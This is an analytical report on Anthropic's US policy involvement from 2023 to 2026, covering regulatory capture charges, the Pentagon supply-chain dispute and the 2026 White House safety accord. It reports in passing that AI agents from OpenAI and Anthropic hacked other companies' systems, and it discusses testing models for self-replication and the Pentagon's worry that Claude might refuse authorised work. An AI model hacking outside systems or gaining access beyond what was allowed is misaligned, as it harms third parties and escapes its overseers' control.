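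Clark's testimony shows how taking part in a policy discussion can help a business. In an addendum to his testimony for a hearing on competition with China, he recommended that agencies buy AI directly from the companies that make it, because going through intermediaries added 4 to 24 months. He wanted the government to approve whole families of models so that each new version wouldn't need separate approval. He also proposed that the executive branch and Congress identify every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to the work.

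These changes might well have made the government more efficient. They would also have made it a much bigger customer for Anthropic and its competitors, yet Anthropic presented them to a congressional committee as expert advice.

### Who would pay for the rules?

The more serious charge against Anthropic is regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes the rules for its own benefit. In his letter to RAND, Cruz wrote that Biden's order would discourage innovation and "protect powerful and established AI companies". Ng had made a similar accusation against large companies in general at the December forum.

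Small startups would have paid very little under Anthropic's registration proposal. A company that built an app on Claude or GPT-4 would not have had to register. The cost would have fallen on the few companies able to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including Anthropic. They would have needed staff to write the reports, protect the weights and run the tests. Google and Microsoft could afford this more easily than Anthropic.

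The rule would have been harder on a newcomer than on the leaders, since the newcomer would have had the same duties but less revenue. This is the best version of the capture argument, but the burden would have been small compared with the cost of training such a model.

Anthropic's choice of 10<sup>26</sup> operations didn't hurt its main rival, OpenAI, either. It exempted both companies' existing models, which was convenient for both. The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10<sup>25</sup>, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. By Epoch AI's estimates, that threshold would have covered GPT-4 but not Claude 2, so a company trying to burden OpenAI would have preferred it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes 10<sup>25</sup> as "at the frontier" and points out that models at that level may already have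 dangerous capabilities.

Other proposals would have put more of the burden on companies besides Anthropic. In its June comment, Anthropic suggested that the government might track advanced AI chips and the export of model weights above a certain level of capability. Chip makers and cloud companies would have had to do much of the chip tracking. Controls on weights would have affected Meta most among the leading companies because, unlike Anthropic, it released weights to the public.

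Anthropic had also already started some of the practices it wanted to make compulsory. It was adopting two-party control when it recommended that the government require it, and it had worked with the Alignment Research Center since November 2022 to test whether its model could copy itself and acquire resources. It would therefore have had less to do to comply with new rules on security and outside testing than a competitor starting from nothing. Its recommendations could have been self-interested, but a company that believed in these practices would also have adopted them early.

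Several requests in the June comment were plainly good for AI developers:

- Anthropic opposed making developers liable for all the harm their models caused, and wanted the companies that built products on them to share the liability.
- It wanted regulators to keep compulsory disclosures narrow, to protect trade secrets.
- It thought the government should not yet require companies to explain how their models reach their answers, because nobody could do it.
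- It asked policymakers not to set fixed standards for AI accountability, at least for the time being.

Reasonable arguments supported all of these. The last is harder to reconcile with Amodei's request seven weeks later for compulsory tests, although he also warned senators that the tests would have to change as regulators learned more.

Anthropic's proposal on auditors came closest to regulatory capture in the usual sense. The company found that outside auditors still depended heavily on its own staff, who knew best how to draw out a model's capabilities. It recommended exchange programs that would place auditors inside AI companies and company employees inside auditing bodies. It acknowledged that this created conflicts of interest, but offered no detailed solution. In other industries, regulators have sometimes become too sympathetic to companies after staff moved between them in this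 way.

Some of Anthropic's positions ran against its commercial interest. It wanted the government to require outside red-teaming of advanced models and to halt the release of any model that was too dangerous and lacked adequate safeguards. In its June comment, Anthropic also supported penalties, if lawmakers designed them carefully, for companies that failed to evaluate their systems and disclose the risks. Amodei told the Senate that strict testing might slow AI development substantially. These measures could have delayed Anthropic's products when it needed revenue, though they would have delayed its competitors' products too.

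Taxpayers would have paid for the NIST request. The $15 million was about 1.5% of what Anthropic had raised by then, so the company could have afforded to fund the work itself, but then the companies would have been paying to have their own products measured. Clark used the term "industrial capture" for the broader problem of a few private companies controlling the most expensive AI systems. A better-funded NIST would have weakened that control slightly. It would also have given Anthropic free tests and a respected source of approval for its models.

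On balance, the policies governments adopted don't look much like the result of regulatory capture. Officials took up the less demanding proposals, such as reports and guidance, and left out the compulsory testing that would have hurt Anthropic and the antitrust guidance that would have helped it. The one binding duty on frontier developers ended when the executive order that imposed it was revoked in January 2025.

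The personal and financial ties around the order are more troubling. Matheny, the head of RAND, was one of the five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, the month before Biden signed the order, which RAND had helped draft. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million that year for work on AI risk, according to Cruz. Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, owned a stake in Anthropic. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

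A foundation backed by an Anthropic investor paid for AI work at a think tank that helped write rules for Anthropic, and the think tank's head was an Anthropic trustee. This gave outsiders good reason to be suspicious, even if everyone involved acted honestly. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, told the Washington Examiner that he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

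The trustees had no financial interest in Anthropic. Cruz overstated the connection when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", since it was a separate organisation. He also pointed out that a member of OpenAI's board had worked at RAND. His letter cites no draft or message in which Matheny, or anyone at Anthropic, asked for a clause that favoured the company.

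## Did frontier status alone guarantee a place in later meetings?

Frontier status alone did not guarantee a place. Nobody from Anthropic attended President Trump's dinner for technology leaders on 4 September 2025, although Claude was then one of the strongest models in the world. The chief executives of the other three companies from the May 2023 meeting all attended. Trump later told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Department of Defense labelled the company a risk to national security. On 29 September 2026, Dario Amodei returned to the White House to sign a voluntary accord on AI safety.

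### The 2025 dinner

*Meet all 33 Silicon Valley power players at Trump's high-profile tech dinner* (Smith, 2025) lists everyone at the table, including the president and first lady. Fortune used generative AI to help draft that article, but Sherwood News' *An interactive who's-who of the tech execs at Trump's White House dinner* has the same 33 names. Sam Altman, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai attended. Mark Zuckerberg, whom the Biden White House had left out of its May 2023 meeting, sat next to Trump.

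Neither list includes anyone from Anthropic, but it is unclear whether Amodei turned down an invitation or never received one. Price (2025), in *Bill Gates, Tim Cook, Mark Zuckerberg got the invite*, names 15 guests whom the White House had confirmed before the dinner, none of them from Anthropic. A list of confirmed guests leaves out people who declined. Elon Musk wasn't on it either, and he said he was invited but couldn't come.

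The guests included Trump's pollster, a senior fundraiser from his 2024 campaign, the founder of a doorbell company and the chief executive of Figma, which makes design software, so the guest list cannot be read as a ranking of AI developers. Sherwood News' *Here are the Trump ties among the tech leaders who had dinner* reports that many of the guests had donated to Trump, publicly supported him or worked for him.

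Trump wanted investment and support, and the guests offered both. He asked Zuckerberg how much Meta would invest in the United States, and Zuckerberg said $600 billion through 2028. Pichai announced $1 billion for education and job training. *Trump Hosts Zuckerberg, Cook, Altman, More at White House Dinner* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin thanking the administration for supporting AI companies "instead of fighting with them".

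Anthropic's models were good enough to merit an invitation. Its best public model was Claude Opus 4.1, then a month old. By the companies' own figures, it solved 74.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, compared with 74.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The government was also a customer. Anthropic later told a court that the Pentagon had been using Claude since March 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

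Politics is a more likely explanation. That June, Amodei had publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in Trump's main budget bill. There may also have been a commercial reason. Anthropic rented most of its computing power and had less to announce than companies building their own data centres, though Figma had no data centres to announce either.

### The Sacks accusation

The quarrel became public in October 2025. Jack Clark had published an essay arguing that some fear of AI was appropriate. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and one of the dinner guests, responded on X by accusing Anthropic of spreading fear as part of a regulatory capture strategy. He also blamed the company for a rush of state AI laws that he said were hurting startups.

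Amodei replied about a week later in a public statement. He listed where Anthropic and the administration agreed, and mentioned Anthropic's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million. He said Anthropic preferred a national standard to a collection of state laws. The company had supported California's SB 53, but that law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

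The revenue threshold is a good answer to the claim about startups, since very few of them earn that much. It is a weaker answer to the charge of regulatory capture, because a law can exempt small companies and still favor one large developer over another. Sacks had offered no evidence that this was Anthropic's purpose.

Anthropic kept trying to improve the relationship. On 4 December, Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties in Washington. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reports that they discussed AI policy, export controls and a goal Amodei shared with Trump, for the United States and its allies to win the AI race.

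### The dispute with the Pentagon

By then Anthropic was also arguing with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had been using Claude under a special usage policy. In September 2025, the month of the dinner, it began to insist that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court petition. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

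The Pentagon held that once it had bought a technology, it had to be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that suppliers shouldn't dictate its operations. Anthropic considered the two uses unsafe. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) relies on an appeals court's opinion for its account of what happened next. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

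The government went beyond cancelling a contract. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger military systems, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. The government had historically used that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department up to 180 days to remove Claude.

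The Pentagon had made two designations under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts:

| Law behind the designation | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal district court in San Francisco | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

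Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given it no chance to respond. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she cited Hegseth's proposal, made days before he called Anthropic a risk, to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its technology. Lin thought that nobody would do this with a company they seriously suspected of sabotage. She agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

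The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges also said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

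The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because an army needs to know whether its software will work when it gives an order, and Anthropic does train Claude to refuse some tasks. But the company had stated both of its restrictions during the contract negotiations, and the Pentagon could have protected itself by buying from someone else. Anthropic argues that the majority's reading would cover almost any government contractor. This is probably an exaggeration, though the reading could cover many companies that build limits into their products.

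The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The D.C. ruling does not keep Anthropic out of the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider the case, if necessary with all its judges. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), and it was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably hear the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number to base a prediction on.

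A think tank close to Trump also opposed the request, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Such warnings had probably helped Anthropic in 2023, but in 2026 its opponents were using them against it in court.

### Access during the dispute

Anthropic's models kept bringing it into contact with the White House even while it was suing the government. In April 2026, an official said the White House chief of staff would meet Amodei about Mythos, a new Anthropic model (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Mythos had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software, so Anthropic gave the full version only to a small group of trusted partners.

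In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected testers. Within days, the administration ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using them, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic then turned the models off for everyone. It said officials had described a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards but had given it few details. The company thought the problem was minor and could affect competing models too. Axios' *Anthropic flies staff to D.C. to clean up White House fight* (2026) describes the company's attempt to resolve the matter in person.

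Unlike with the 2023 invitations, officials now had to deal with Anthropic because of what its models could do, whether or not they liked the company. Lin noted in August that the government was still discussing the use of Mythos for sensitive work.

### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump brought a large group of technology executives to the White House. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI): Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Alex Karp of Palantir among those who attended but didn't sign. It is unclear why Microsoft, a signatory of the 2023 commitments, didn't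 sign.

Trump wanted to show that the industry could govern itself. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked other companies' systems, and public concern was growing. The vice president said that day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls Amodei the industry's leading advocate for slowing the development of frontier AI. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump.

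The accord is one page long and has four layers of controls, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out. Here is how they compare with the July 2023 commitments:

| Subject | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks by outsiders | Independent experts red-team new models | An independent auditor assesses whether the company's controls work |
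| Checks by the company | Staff red-team new models | Controls during training and use, with a team to test them and fix problems |
| Role of the board | None | An independent committee of directors oversees the system and receives reports |
| Models acting on their own | Tests of tool use and self-replication | Controls to stop models hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems |
| Public reports, labels on AI-generated images, rewards for finding flaws | Yes | Not among the four layers |
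| Deadlines | None | None at first; the companies agreed some in December |
| Penalties | None | None |

The main change is from testing models to auditing companies. A red-teaming exercise can find a flaw in a model on a particular day, while an auditor can check whether the company's monitoring works and whether anyone fixes the problems it finds. Directors who receive the reports will also find it harder to say they didn't know about a danger. However, the four layers require less publication than the 2023 commitments did. Reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the company hires the auditor.

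The accord is no easier to enforce than the earlier promises. Trump called it "morally binding", which has no legal effect, though the text leaves open turning its measures into law over time. The accord may still have indirect force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually change what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A company that hired no auditor might then have more trouble defending itself after an accident.

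The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could create an antitrust problem. Plaintiffs had already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. In June 2023, Anthropic had asked for official guidance on such cooperation.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and write a report within 120 days. Its four leaders include Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the department that had excluded Claude, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission, which is the US consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's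 AI Strategy* (2026). Sacks had accused Anthropic of doing something similar.

Representatives of the six signatories, including Anthropic, met members of the force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date. These dates will let outsiders see whether the companies are late, but there is still no penalty for lateness.

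### What was frontier status worth?

The three White House occasions differed in more than the guest list:

| | 4 May 2023 | 4 September 2025 | 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Biden | Trump | Trump |
| What the host wanted | A discussion of AI risks | Investment pledges and public support | A public agreement on self-policing |
| Who came | Four AI chief executives and senior officials | 33 people, many from outside AI | A large group of technology executives, six of whom signed |
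| Anthropic's models | Second to GPT-4 in blind comparisons | About level with OpenAI's best on a programming test | Good enough at finding security flaws that Anthropic limited access |
| Anthropic | Invited and attended | Absent; unclear whether invited | Attended and signed |

Anthropic was at least as close to the frontier in September 2025 as in May 2023, so its models don't explain its absence from the dinner. The change of president doesn't fully explain the pattern either, because Trump hosted both later events and his administration's relations with Anthropic were much worse at the time of the accord than at the time of the dinner.

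Each event's purpose explains the pattern better. Trump could celebrate investment without Anthropic, and a guest who disagreed with him about regulation might have spoiled the evening. An accord on controlling frontier models would have looked incomplete without a company that trained some of the most powerful ones and had disclosed that its own agents had hacked outsiders. The May 2023 meeting was more like the accord because it was about the safety of the companies' own models.

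Three events are too few to establish a rule, and an undisclosed invitation to the dinner would weaken the case for a political explanation. Frontier status wasn't strictly required to sign the accord, since Nvidia signed it and is mainly a chip maker. Frontier status seems to have helped most when a government wanted something that only the developers of powerful models could provide. It didn't make the government friendly, as Anthropic's representatives discussed auditors with the task force about two weeks after the administration had asked a court to let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude.
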